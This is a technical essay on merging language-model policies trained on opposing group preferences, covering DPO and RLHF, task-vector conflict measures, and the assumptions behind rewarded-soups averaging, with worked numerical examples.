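# Interference and conflict when merging policies trained on opposing group preferences

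## Group-specific policies and the ways a merge can fail

Model merging combines the weights of several trained neural networks into a single network, with no further training. The merged network takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists aligning language models with human preferences as one of its uses. For example, when groups of people disagree, a developer can fine-tune a separate copy of a language model on each group's preferences, then average the copies into one model for everybody. When the groups want opposite things, this can fail in several ways, some caused by merging and others by the disagreement itself.

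As a running example, take two answers to a question about sleeping better, both from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, late caffeine and a dark bedroom. The other has headings, steps for tonight, daily habits with their effect on the body clock, and a note on when to see a clinician. Suppose that one group of users wants short, plain answers and another wants long ones written for experts. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained separate models for very similar preferences, with one pair for answers that an elementary school student could follow and answers that only a PhD student could, and another pair for concise and exhaustive answers.

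### Training a policy for one group

A language model is a policy in the sense that, given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities by changing the model's weights.

The classic way to move the probabilities towards what people like is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps. The developer first trains a model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a score r(x, y). Finally, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process.

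Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics. Under the usual model of choice, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This has an awkward consequence for a divided population. If half the annotators prefer the short answer and half the long one, the probability is one half, so the best-fitting scores are equal. The reward model comes out indifferent between two answers about which no annotator was indifferent.

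Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀. The divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

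Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs that formula backwards. If the reward determines the ratio of new to old probability, then the ratio also reveals a reward, and the policy can learn from the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

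Either method can produce a group policy, meaning a policy fine-tuned on the preferences of one group only.

Many developers save memory by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, write a layer's output for an input u as W₀u + (α/r)BAu, where W₀ is the frozen weight matrix, B and A are thin trainable matrices of rank r, and α is a scaling constant. Each trained policy is the base model plus a small adapter, so a developer can keep an adapter for every group using little storage.

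### The merge and its rival

Let θ₀ stand for the weights of the shared base model, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of the plain group's policy and the expert group's policy. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the name task vector to the difference that fine-tuning makes:

τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ and τ₂ = θ₂ − θ₀.

A linear merge is a weighted average of the fine-tuned weights. Because the group weights λ₁ and λ₂ add up to one, it is also the base model plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

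θ_merge = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂.

With LoRA, a layer's task vector is the product (α/r)BA. Averaging B and A separately and then multiplying them gives a different merge from averaging the products.

The shared base model is essential because networks fine-tuned from it keep their hidden units in the same order. As Song and Zheng explain, reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change the function it computes, so two networks trained from scratch have no common ordering, and averaging them mixes unrelated features.

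Moving a model's weights in a particular direction can change its behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic generations fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Merging policies from opposed groups might have a similar effect, because adding the second group's opposite vector could suppress the behaviour that the first group's vector encodes.

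The alternative to merging is joint training, in which the developer combines the rewards before training and fits one policy to μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the weights of the two groups. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) compare joint training with merging policies trained on different rewards. They argue against joint training because it needs a new run for every weighting, and small changes in the weighting can change the solution a good deal, so covering the possible trade-offs takes many runs. Merging takes one run per group. The developer can pick λ₁ and λ₂ afterwards by trying values on validation prompts, and can change them later if the expert group turns out to be larger than expected.

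Merging also reduces the training needed to add new groups. Jang and colleagues started with three dimensions of preference and two options in each, for eight combinations. Adding two more options for style raised the number to sixteen. They had to retrain their jointly trained baseline on all sixteen, whereas merging needed only two additional policies. Rame and colleagues add that the training runs need no communication, so each group's data can stay where it is. For example, a hospital and a patients' association could each train a policy without showing the other its records.

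The drawback of merging is that no training step uses both groups' preferences. Joint training scores each response for both groups and corrects the policy, but a merged policy gets no such correction. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that nothing guarantees that a merged adapter behaves like one trained at the same weighting. They measured the difference on a 7-billion-parameter model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two objectives. For each of five target weightings, they merged the policies trained at the two nearest weightings and compared the result with a policy trained at the target itself. They detected a difference in five of the ten comparisons. They ran each training only once, so the numbers are rough. The test was also easier than merging a plain policy with an expert policy, which have each trained on only one side, because most of the policies they merged had already trained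 on a blend of the two objectives.

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang and colleagues merged policies for one preference from each dimension, for instance elementary level, very informative and friendly. They never merged policies for opposing preferences, such as elementary level and PhD level, so their success does not show whether such a merge would work.

### Three bad outcomes

The simplest failure is cancellation. If the expert group's task vector is roughly the negative of the plain group's, the two nearly cancel when merged with equal weights, and θ_merge is close to θ₀. Both groups then get the base model's middling answer about sleep.

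Task vectors seldom mirror each other so neatly, and then pieces of each may survive. The merged policy might write two sentences, as the plain group likes, and fill them with terms such as "sleep homeostasis" that only the expert group understands. That patchwork is too dense for one group and too thin for the other. A behaviour can also drop out altogether: *CoMerge*, a 2026 paper on merging models for several tasks, warns that a merge of an instruction-following model with a safety-trained one may lose the safety guardrails. (*CoMerge* (2026) puts this down to conflicts between parameters.)

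An average score can hide large errors about individual groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a case with two equal groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall rate of 50%, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A developer therefore has to score a merge for each group separately.

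The third outcome is damaged text that neither group wants, such as loops, broken sentences, or answers that become incoherent. The damage may predate the merge, so the individual policies need checking first. Before any merging, some of the policies that Tsoi and Dönmez trained produced answers averaging around 970 words, and more than 95% of the answers repeated some four-word sequence.

### Preference conflict or interference

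We can sort these outcomes by plotting each policy as a point on a chart. The horizontal axis shows how satisfied the plain group is, and the vertical axis shows how satisfied the expert group is. The Pareto front is the upper right edge of the achievable points. It contains the policies that nobody can improve for one group without making them worse for the other. The plain policy sits near the lower right end of that edge, and the expert policy sits near the upper left.

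| Policy | Plain group | Expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45 | 45 |
| Plain policy | 90 | 20 |
| Expert policy | 20 | 90 |
| Coin toss between those two policies | 55 | 55 |
| Joint training with equal weights | 65 | 65 |
| Merge that keeps what the groups share | 64 | 64 |
| Merge that cancels | 45 | 45 |
| Merge with damaged text | 15 | 15 |

This comparison assumes that the joint-trained policy lies on the front. The merge at 64 is then practically on the front too, but both groups still score some way below the 90 that their own policy would give them. That loss is preference conflict, which comes from the groups' preferences, and no merging method can remove it as long as one policy must answer the same prompt for both groups without knowing who is asking. The merge at 45 lies well below the front. Each group loses 45 points against its own policy, 25 from the conflict and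 20 from interference, the loss that combining the weights adds. A better merging method, such as TIES, which settles clashes between task vectors parameter by parameter, could recover only those 20 points. The coin toss, which picks one of the two group policies at random for each prompt, scores 55 and provides a useful floor. A merge that stays at or above this floor at every weighting has the property called linear mode connectivity.

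There is reason to think that some interference is repairable. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes work on whether merging destroys what the separate models had learned or merely hides it, and the evidence favoured hiding. However, that work, like much of the merging literature, concerned different tasks rather than opposing preferences. Ilharco and colleagues, for example, found that adding pairs of task vectors for image classification kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. Matching the specialists is a fair target there, because one network can recognise both traffic signs and satellite images. No single policy can match the specialists for opposed groups, so a shortfall against them reflects both conflict and interference without separating the two.

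Cancellation can be the correct result of a merge. Suppose each group's reward has a common part q, for being correct and readable, and an opposed part s, for being short and plain, so that r₁ = q + s and r₂ = q − s. With equal weights the average is q, so joint training would improve correctness and readability and put no pressure on length in either direction. A merge that kept the gains in q but lost the pushes towards short and long answers would match joint training. If there is no common part, the average reward is zero and, by the formula for the best policy, joint training returns the base model. Every policy is then on the front, since whatever one group gains the other loses, so a merge that cancels completely is not a failure. Real groups nearly always share some q, since hardly anyone wants garbled text. Damaged text is therefore by far the clearest sign of interference, provided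 that the group policies themselves produce good text.

In practice nobody knows where the front is. Rame and colleagues acknowledge this and use jointly trained policies, with the same base model and training procedure, as a substitute. The substitute is imperfect, since merges outperformed joint training in one of their experiments, on image generation. A merge is certainly below the front if a jointly trained policy beats it for both groups, but a merge that only equals joint training could also be below the front, because a better training run might beat both.

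The room for compromise along a front also depends on which two preferences are being combined. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained jointly on one pair of summarisation rewards scored similarly across the whole range of weightings, so the front was nearly a point. Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness improved together at every weighting they tried. In their main experiment, however, no weighting improved both helpfulness and concision, a pair whose conflict is similar to the one between the plain and expert groups.

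## Measuring the conflict before merging, in the preference data and in the weights

Before merging, a developer can check for conflict in the preference data and the task vectors. The preference data show whether the plain group and the expert group want different answers. The task vectors show whether training moved the same weights in opposite directions for the two groups. Weights often move in opposite directions even when the groups agree, so this movement alone does not show that their preferences conflict.

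### How often the groups disagree

The simplest measure of preference conflict is the preference-pair conflict rate. Tsoi and Dönmez compute it for two objectives, such as helpfulness and correctness, but it works the same way for two groups who have compared the same pairs of responses. The developer drops every pair on which either group has no preference, and then calculates

conflict rate = (pairs on which the groups prefer different responses) / (all remaining pairs).

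Suppose the plain and expert groups both compare the same 1,000 pairs of answers, and at least one group is undecided on 200 of them. If they choose differently on 480 of the other 800, the conflict rate is 0.6. The rate ranges from 0, when the groups agree on every pair they both decided, to 1, when they disagree on all of them.

Some of this disagreement is noise, because people choose inconsistently. If each group's recorded choice is wrong 10% of the time, independently, two groups with identical tastes will still differ on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. The developer can measure this noise by splitting each group at random and checking how often its two halves disagree. When half of one group is then compared with half of the other, only disagreement above the within-group rate is evidence of preference conflict.

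The conflict rate also depends on which responses people compare. In the earlier example, the groups' rewards are r₁ = q + s and r₂ = q − s, where q is the quality both groups value and s is the part they value in opposite ways. If Δq and Δs are the differences in q and s between the two responses in a pair, the groups choose differently exactly when |Δs| > |Δq|. When one response in most pairs is garbled, |Δq| is usually large, so the conflict rate will be low even if the groups disagree strongly about length.

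Filtering the data can therefore change the measured conflict rate. In one data set, Tsoi and Dönmez measured a rate of 0.159 between helpfulness and verbosity when they kept only pairs of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), about a third of the pairs. The rate was 0.226 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which kept nearly all of them.

### Whether the base model's better answers suit both groups

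The responses in a data set may look nothing like the base model's own. The reference-model score correlation deals with this by using responses from the model that training will start from. The developer generates a response to each of a few hundred prompts, scores every response for both groups, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores:

ρ = Cov(r₁, r₂) / √( Var(r₁) · Var(r₂) ).

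A correlation near 1 means that the answers one group would like best are also the other group's favourites. Training can then please both groups by making those answers more likely. In the q and s example, if the two parts vary independently, the formula becomes

ρ = ( Var(q) − Var(s) ) / ( Var(q) + Var(s) ).

The correlation is positive whenever the base model's answers vary more in shared quality than in the disputed part, so it can miss a conflict. If the base model always writes answers of about the same length, Var(s) is small and the correlation is high even for groups with opposite views on length. The conflict appears only once training starts to produce answers much shorter or longer than the base model's.

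A high correlation is suspect for two further reasons. First, Tsoi and Dönmez generated only one response per prompt, so part of the variation in scores comes from differences between prompts. A hard question can lower both scores, which raises the correlation without showing which answer each group would choose. Generating several responses per prompt and correlating their deviations from the prompt's average would remove this effect. Second, they scored both objectives with the same reward model, and any error that affects both scores raises the correlation.

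### How well the two measures predicted joint training

Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether the measures could predict which objectives a single model can improve together. They used seven pairs of objectives from two data sets, and every pair included helpfulness. People scored the responses in HelpSteer, which has 10,459 prompts, and GPT-4 scored those in UltraFeedback, which has 63,967. The models had 7 billion parameters, and each training run used a single random seed.

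Their form of joint training was multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which adds a second objective to DPO. It takes its pairs from the helpfulness data and minimises

−log σ( [ d − (1 − w) m ] / w ), with m = r₂(x, y⁺) − r₂(x, y⁻),

where d is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, which grows as the policy comes to favour the preferred response, w is the weight on helpfulness, and r₂ is a reward model for the other objective. If the more helpful response is also better on the other objective, m is positive and the policy has to favour that response more strongly to reach the same loss. If it is worse, m is negative and a weaker preference is enough. Reversing the sign of m trains for the opposite quality, so the verbosity data could also train models for concision.

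For each setting, they trained models at five or six values of w, had each model answer 400 new prompts, and compared the scores with those of the starting model.

| Data set | Objective paired with helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weightings that improved both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | All |
| HelpSteer | Coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | All |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
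| HelpSteer | Verbosity | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer | Concision | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

On HelpSteer, the measures predicted the results of merging well. Correctness had a very high correlation with helpfulness and hardly any conflict, and at w = 0.1 both improved, helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Concision had by far the highest conflict rate and traded off clearly against helpfulness. At w = 0.1, answers averaged 41 words and helpfulness fell to 0.573. At w = 0.8, helpfulness reached 0.696, but answers averaged 217 words, more than the starting model's. At w = 0.4, answers were clearly more concise and helpfulness was 0.628, a gain of 0.007 that Tsoi and Dönmez do not count as an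 improvement.

The conflict rate was the only warning sign for concision, since the correlation was weakly positive. The concision row is not an independent test, though, because its figures follow from the verbosity row. Reversing an objective changes a conflict rate of 0.226 to 0.774 and flips the sign of the correlation.

The measures failed on UltraFeedback. All three pairs had high correlations and modest conflict rates, yet every trained model scored below its starting model on the second objective. This may not mean that the objectives conflict, because these models wrote up to 970 words and repeated themselves in nearly every answer. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a repetition penalty and a block on repeated four-token sequences, average length fell by 59%, helpfulness rose by 0.137 and the second objective rose by 0.125. On HelpSteer, the same treatment roughly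 halved the length but changed the average scores by less than 0.01.

With repetition under control, honesty and instruction-following improved together with helpfulness at every weighting, as expected from the measures. Truthfulness fell, with a best score of 0.574 against 0.595 for the starting model. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text and how the reward model scored it. The experiment can't separate these two causes, because the new answers differed in wording and content as well as length, and the same reward model scored both sets. It also can't show that GPT-4's labels were to blame, since the two data sets differed in their prompts and starting models too.

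A related experiment suggests that the conflict rate alone doesn't determine the outcome. For helpfulness and instruction-following, Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the second reward model on only the pairs where the two objectives disagreed. Although the conflict rate in that subset was 1, the policies came close to a trade-off but didn't reach one.

These results suggest the measures are useful, but five HelpSteer settings with one run each are too few to set a threshold above which two groups need separate policies. The results also come from joint training on qualities that the same annotators scored side by side. Real groups may differ in several qualities at once, and merging adds the risk of interference, which no measure of the preference data can detect.

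### Sign conflicts between task vectors

Once both group policies are trained, the developer can compare their task vectors, τ₁ and τ₂. A sign conflict occurs at parameter i when one fine-tune raises it and the other lowers it, so that τ₁ᵢ · τ₂ᵢ < 0. The sign conflict rate is the share of parameters with a sign conflict.

The sign conflict rate depends heavily on which parameters the developer counts. Most changes in a task vector are tiny, so researchers often keep only the largest and set the rest to zero. If two task vectors are unrelated and the developer keeps the largest 20% of changes in each, the kept changes overlap in about 4% of all parameters, and half of those have opposite signs. The conflict rate is then 2% of all parameters, or 50% of the overlapping ones. If the developer keeps every change, the rate is 50% by either measure. A reported rate therefore means little without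 the share of changes kept and the denominator.

In an appendix to *TIES-Merging*, which introduced the TIES method, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) compared ten copies of BERT, an early language model, that had all learned the same task, and did this for three tasks. As they kept more parameters, the share with a sign conflict rose to almost 80%. They found a similar degree of conflict between models trained on different tasks. Their explanation is that a large network has many subsets of parameters that could do the same job, so separate training runs can move the same parameter in different directions.

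The 80% figure is also less striking because it covers ten models at once. Ten coin tosses all land the same way only once in 512 tries, so ten unrelated task vectors with no zeros would conflict in sign on 99.8% of parameters. For two models the figure would be 50%, and measured rates are close to that. *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization* (2025) reports 43% to 45% for pairs of BERT models fine-tuned on different language tasks.

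A sign-agreement rate near 50% does not mean that a merge will fail. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. One copy learned the easiest tasks and the other learned tasks one level harder. The signs of their weight changes agreed no more often than chance, yet merges of the two copies did about as well on 168 test tasks as a jointly trained model. The test was weak, because all the trained models solved between 12% and 16% of the tasks and only a large difference would have been detectable.

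Two policies trained for the plain group with different random seeds might conflict on half of their shared parameters, so the same rate between the plain and expert policies would not show that the groups disagree. The right baseline is the conflict rate between the two plain-group policies, and a plain-expert rate well above that would be worth investigating.

A sign conflict rate also gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a Coherence Ratio that takes size into account. But the ratio's layer averages had a correlation of 0.998 with plain sign agreement, so accounting for size hardly changed which layers appeared to conflict most.

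### The angle between task vectors

The cosine between two task vectors sums up their relation in one number, and large changes count for more:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / ( ‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖ ).

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both have length n, their equal-weight average has length n√((1 + cos)/2). The average keeps 71% of the length at a cosine of 0, 22% at −0.9, and none at −1, so a strongly negative cosine means that averaging will cancel most of both vectors.

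We can work out when opposed preferences should produce one, at least for the first step of DPO. At the start of training the policy equals the starting policy, so the expression inside σ is zero for every pair. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses then exactly reverses that pair's push on the weights. Suppose that both groups label the same pairs and that training uses them all at once. Let a be the total push from the pairs on which the groups agree, and c the plain group's push from the disputed pairs. The plain policy moves along a + c and the expert policy along a − c, and the product of these two directions is

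(a + c) · (a − c) = ‖a‖² − ‖c‖².

The cosine is negative only if the summed gradient from the disputed pairs is larger in norm than the summed gradient from the agreed pairs. Two groups can therefore disagree about many pairs and still start with a positive cosine. After the first step, the policies have different weights and are trained on different random batches, so the relation no longer holds exactly.

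With LoRA the developer can compute the cosine without building the full matrices. McClendon uses the identity

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = ⟨B₁ᵀB₂, A₁A₂ᵀ⟩,

where the brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. For adapters of rank 16, the matrices on the right are only 16 by 16.

McClendon measured a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10 between the two AppWorld models. He compared it with a floor, the cosine between random adapters of the same shape, and a ceiling, the cosine between two points in a single training run. The measured value was well above the floor and well below the ceiling, so the models had learned a little in common. Without this comparison, a reader could attribute the low cosine to the adapters' random starting values.

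The cosine has been a poor predictor of how well a merge performs. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) tested pairs of image classifiers and found that the cosine "barely tracks" the accuracy each pair loses. An estimate of how one model's task vector would shift the other model's outputs, made from 256 unlabelled examples, tracked the losses closely. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 measures on 190 pairs of image classifiers and five merging methods. No measure was enough alone, and the best weighted combinations correlated with the merged model's accuracy at 0.45 to 0.70. Higher values of some measures went with better merges under one method and worse merges under another. The most dependable measures were based on gradients, the directions in which each task's data would push the weights.

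That finding fits the calculation for DPO, where the agreement between the groups' gradients depends directly on the disputed pairs. A developer could measure this agreement at the base model before any fine-tuning. However, the evidence for gradients as a predictor comes from image classifiers with compatible tasks, and *Will it Merge?* (2026) points instead to how well the base model already performs on the fine-tuning data. It found that structural properties of the weights correlated poorly with success.

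Researchers disagree about which cosine between task vectors is best for merging. McClendon cites one experiment in which raising the cosine, with each model's own performance held fixed, made the merge collapse. He also cites a study in which the cosine was only weakly related to the outcome. When models have different skills, vectors at right angles are usually welcome because neither skill interferes with the other. A cosine near zero between the plain and expert policies is not similarly reassuring, because both groups judge the same answers.

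### Smaller updates after reinforcement learning

The training method also affects how much two task vectors conflict. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a fixed set of responses, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own responses. They trained specialist models for mathematics, code, instruction-following, logic puzzles and ranking, mostly from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and merged them in pairs.

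Reinforcement learning led to lower sign conflict rates whatever share of the parameters they kept, and the advantage was clearest among the largest changes. The merged models also kept more of their skill:

| Training | Average score before merging | After plain averaging | After TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.1 | 47.9 (−26%) | 49.9 (−23%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.2 | 60.1 (−17%) | 67.1 (−7%) |

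Ren and colleagues report an average score of 61.5 for supervised fine-tuning before merging, but their five task scores average 65.1. Their reported losses of 22% and 19% are therefore smaller than those calculated from the task scores. Most of the loss in the reinforcement-learning models was on logic puzzles. Under plain averaging, the puzzle score fell from 85.2 to 37.8, while scores on the other four tasks fell by between 2% and 6%. Reinforcement learning's advantage on mathematics, code and instruction-following held for three algorithms and for base models of 3, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

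The most striking difference was in the size of the updates. For mathematics, the task vector had a length of 6.50 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the model's own correct responses gave 2.36, so learning from its own output explains part of the reduction. Ren and colleagues attribute more of it to the way reinforcement learning scales each update. A response moves the weights in proportion to how far its reward differs from the average, so the updates shrink once the model solves nearly every problem and the rewards stop differing.

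The length of the task vectors matters because it affects Song and Zheng's bound on the loss of an equal-weight merge. The merge's loss exceeds the average loss of the two policies, which is the expected loss from choosing one of them at random, by at most (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where K limits how sharply the loss can curve. If both task vectors have length n, this equals (K/4)n²(1 − cos). Changing the vectors from perpendicular to exactly opposite doubles the bound, and making both one-eighth as long divides it by 64. K is unknown for a large language model, so the bound can't be calculated for a particular merge, but it suggests that a developer should record the lengths of the task vectors along with the cosine.

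Besides length, the direction of the other model's update mattered. Ren and colleagues moved each specialist's weights towards the merge, and then moved them the same distance in a random direction. The random change did little harm to either the supervised or the reinforcement-learning models. The change towards the merge hurt the supervised models but left the reinforcement-learning models stable.

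Two other differences in training could each account for part of the gap. The learning rate was five times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning. The researchers also fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction-following together before reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement-learning specialists began with some of the skills that the merge needed to preserve.

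The benefit also might not carry over to opposed groups. On a mathematics problem, the rewards stop varying once the model finds the correct answer, so the updates fade. A policy trained on preferences with a penalty for leaving the starting policy keeps giving some probability to responses its group likes less, so its rewards keep varying and its updates need not fade. DPO falls between the two methods because it learns from a fixed set of responses but uses both preferred and rejected ones. Ren and colleagues did not test it. A developer comparing methods for the plain and expert groups should compare policies that satisfy their own groups equally well, because otherwise a short task vector may only mean that the policy has learned little of what its group wants.

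### Which measures to take, and in what order

The measures of the preference data come first because they can save the cost of training.

1. Have both groups compare the same pairs of responses, including pairs that are equally good but differ in the disputed quality, such as length. Compute the conflict rate between the groups and within each group, and break it down by type of prompt. A rate no higher than the one within groups is a reason to try a single policy for everybody. A much higher rate shows preference conflict.

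2. Generate several responses per prompt from the base model, score them for each group, and compute the correlation within prompts. A high correlation together with a low conflict rate suggests that joint training could improve both groups' scores. If the two measures disagree, look at whether the base model's answers vary at all in the disputed quality before trusting either.

3. Train the group policies, score each of them for both groups, and check the length and repetition of their answers. If the text is already poor, neither the scores nor a later merge can reveal much about the groups.

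4. Measure the lengths of the task vectors, their cosine and their sign conflict rate at a stated share of parameters, and take the same measurements for two policies trained for one group with different seeds. A strongly negative cosine predicts that equal weights will cancel much of what the policies learned. A sign conflict rate near 50%, or a cosine near zero, supports no conclusion about the groups or about the merge.

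5. Make the merge and score it for each group against a jointly trained policy. Averaging two sets of weights takes far less computing than training them, so there is little reason to reject a merge on the strength of a cosine when the developer could simply test it.

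## Averaging policies that pull in opposite directions

The linear merge is the simplest merge to test. Rame and colleagues made the standard case for using it on policies trained with different rewards, a method they named rewarded soups. The method rests on two assumptions, which they call working hypotheses because the support for them is mainly experimental.

The first is linear mode connectivity, under which no merge scores below a weighted coin toss between the two group policies. If r_k(θ) is the average reward that group k gives to the answers of a policy with weights θ, this means that, for both groups and for all merging weights,

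r_k(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂) ≥ λ₁ r_k(θ₁) + λ₂ r_k(θ₂).

Rame and colleagues require this condition to hold for every reward at once, whereas earlier researchers on connectivity required it only for a single measure, such as accuracy.

The other assumption, Pareto optimality, is much stronger. It holds that as λ₁ moves from 0 to 1, the merged policies trace out the whole Pareto front, so that for any weighting of the groups, some merge is as good as the best policy joint training could produce. In the earlier table, the coin toss gave each group a score of 55 and joint training gave each 65. A merge that gave each group 56 would satisfy connectivity but still be well short of the front.

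Neither assumption requires the merge to be better than the base model, which matters a good deal for opposed groups.

### The argument from quadratic rewards

To explain why averaging might work, Rame and colleagues approximate each group's reward by a quadratic function of the weights:

r_i(θ) = r_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖².

The reward is highest at the group's own policy θ_i and falls with the square of the distance from it. The number η_i sets how steeply it falls. If the developer gives the groups weights μ₁ and μ₂, the combined reward μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ has its maximum where its gradient is zero, at

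θ* = (μ₁η₁θ₁ + μ₂η₂θ₂) / (μ₁η₁ + μ₂η₂).

The best possible policy is a weighted average of the two group policies, so it is a linear merge. Its merging weights are proportional to μ_i η_i, where μ_i is the weight of group i and η_i is the steepness of its reward. They equal the group weights only if both rewards are equally steep.

The result requires each training run to reach the maximum of its own reward. The policies must also stay close enough together for a quadratic to be a fair approximation, which is one reason to start from a shared base model. Finally, each reward must be concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction. Concave rewards satisfy connectivity by definition, so the calculation is no evidence that connectivity holds for real policies. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) has a similar theorem for models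 that generate motion, which also relies on the reward being concave between the two policies.

Rame and colleagues then relax the assumption that a reward is equally steep in all directions. They let group i have a separate steepness η_iʲ for each parameter j. The best value of parameter j is still an average of the two policies' values, but the expert policy's share in it is now

μ₂η₂ʲ / (μ₁η₁ʲ + μ₂η₂ʲ),

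which can differ from one parameter to the next. A linear merge has to use the same share for all of them, and that is the only source of loss in this model. Let M be the largest ratio between the groups' steepness on any parameter. Suppose that each group would lose the same amount Δ if it had to use the other's policy, and that the groups have equal weight. The bound on the best merge's shortfall then simplifies to

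(Δ/4) · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))².

The shortfall is zero when M is 1, at most 3% of Δ when M is 2, at most 17% when M is 10, and never more than 25%. It therefore arises because the groups care about different parameters to different degrees. The distance between what the groups want, which enters through Δ, only makes an existing shortfall larger.

### Opposite wishes of equal strength

A model with a single parameter t illustrates this for opposed groups. The base model has t = 0. The plain group's reward is −(t − 1)² and the expert group's is −(t + 1)², so training moves the plain group's policy to t = 1 and the expert group's to t = −1.

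| Policy | Plain group | Expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy, t = 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Expert policy, t = −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Coin toss between them | −2 | −2 |
| Equal merge, t = 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base model, t = 0 | −1 | −1 |

The merge beats the coin toss for both groups, so connectivity holds. The average of the two rewards is −t² − 1, which is highest at t = 0, so the merge is also the best policy when the groups are weighted equally. Both working hypotheses are true here, but after two training runs the developer has only recovered the base model.

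Multiplying out the squares shows why. The rewards are −1 − t² + 2t and −1 − t² − 2t. Both contain −t², which works like the penalty for leaving the starting policy, and they differ only in the sign of 2t. With equal weights, the 2t terms cancel and only the pull back to the starting policy remains. Joint training would also end at the starting policy, so no better merging method could help.

Unequal weights shift the policy toward the group with more weight. If the plain group counts for 70% and the expert group for 30%, the best policy is t = 0.4, which scores −0.36 for the plain group and −1.96 for the expert group. The plain group does better than it would under equal weights, but only because the expert group does worse. Choosing λ here means deciding which group must accept a lower score.

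### When one group cares more steeply

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example in which equal averaging goes wrong. There are two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The first group (plain) has its policy at (1, 1), and the second (expert) has its policy at (3, −1). Both groups care equally about x, but the expert group's reward falls four times as steeply in y. Averaging the policies equally gives (2, 0). The best point for equal group weights is (2, −0.6), because moving y from 0 to −0.6 raises the expert group's reward more than it lowers the plain group's.

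| Policy | Plain group | Expert group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | −4.00 | −10.00 | −7.00 |
| Equal merge, (2, 0) | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
| Best linear merge, (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Best policy at equal weights, (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |
| Best policy at 70/30 weights, (1.6, −0.26) | −1.96 | −4.13 | −3.04 |

Most of the loss is avoidable without any new training. Raising the expert policy's share from one half to 5/7 improves the average from −3.5 to −2.86. The remaining 0.26 is out of reach for a linear merge, since x calls for equal shares and y for shares of one to four. (The general form of the bound, with M = 4, allows a shortfall of up to 0.62 here.)

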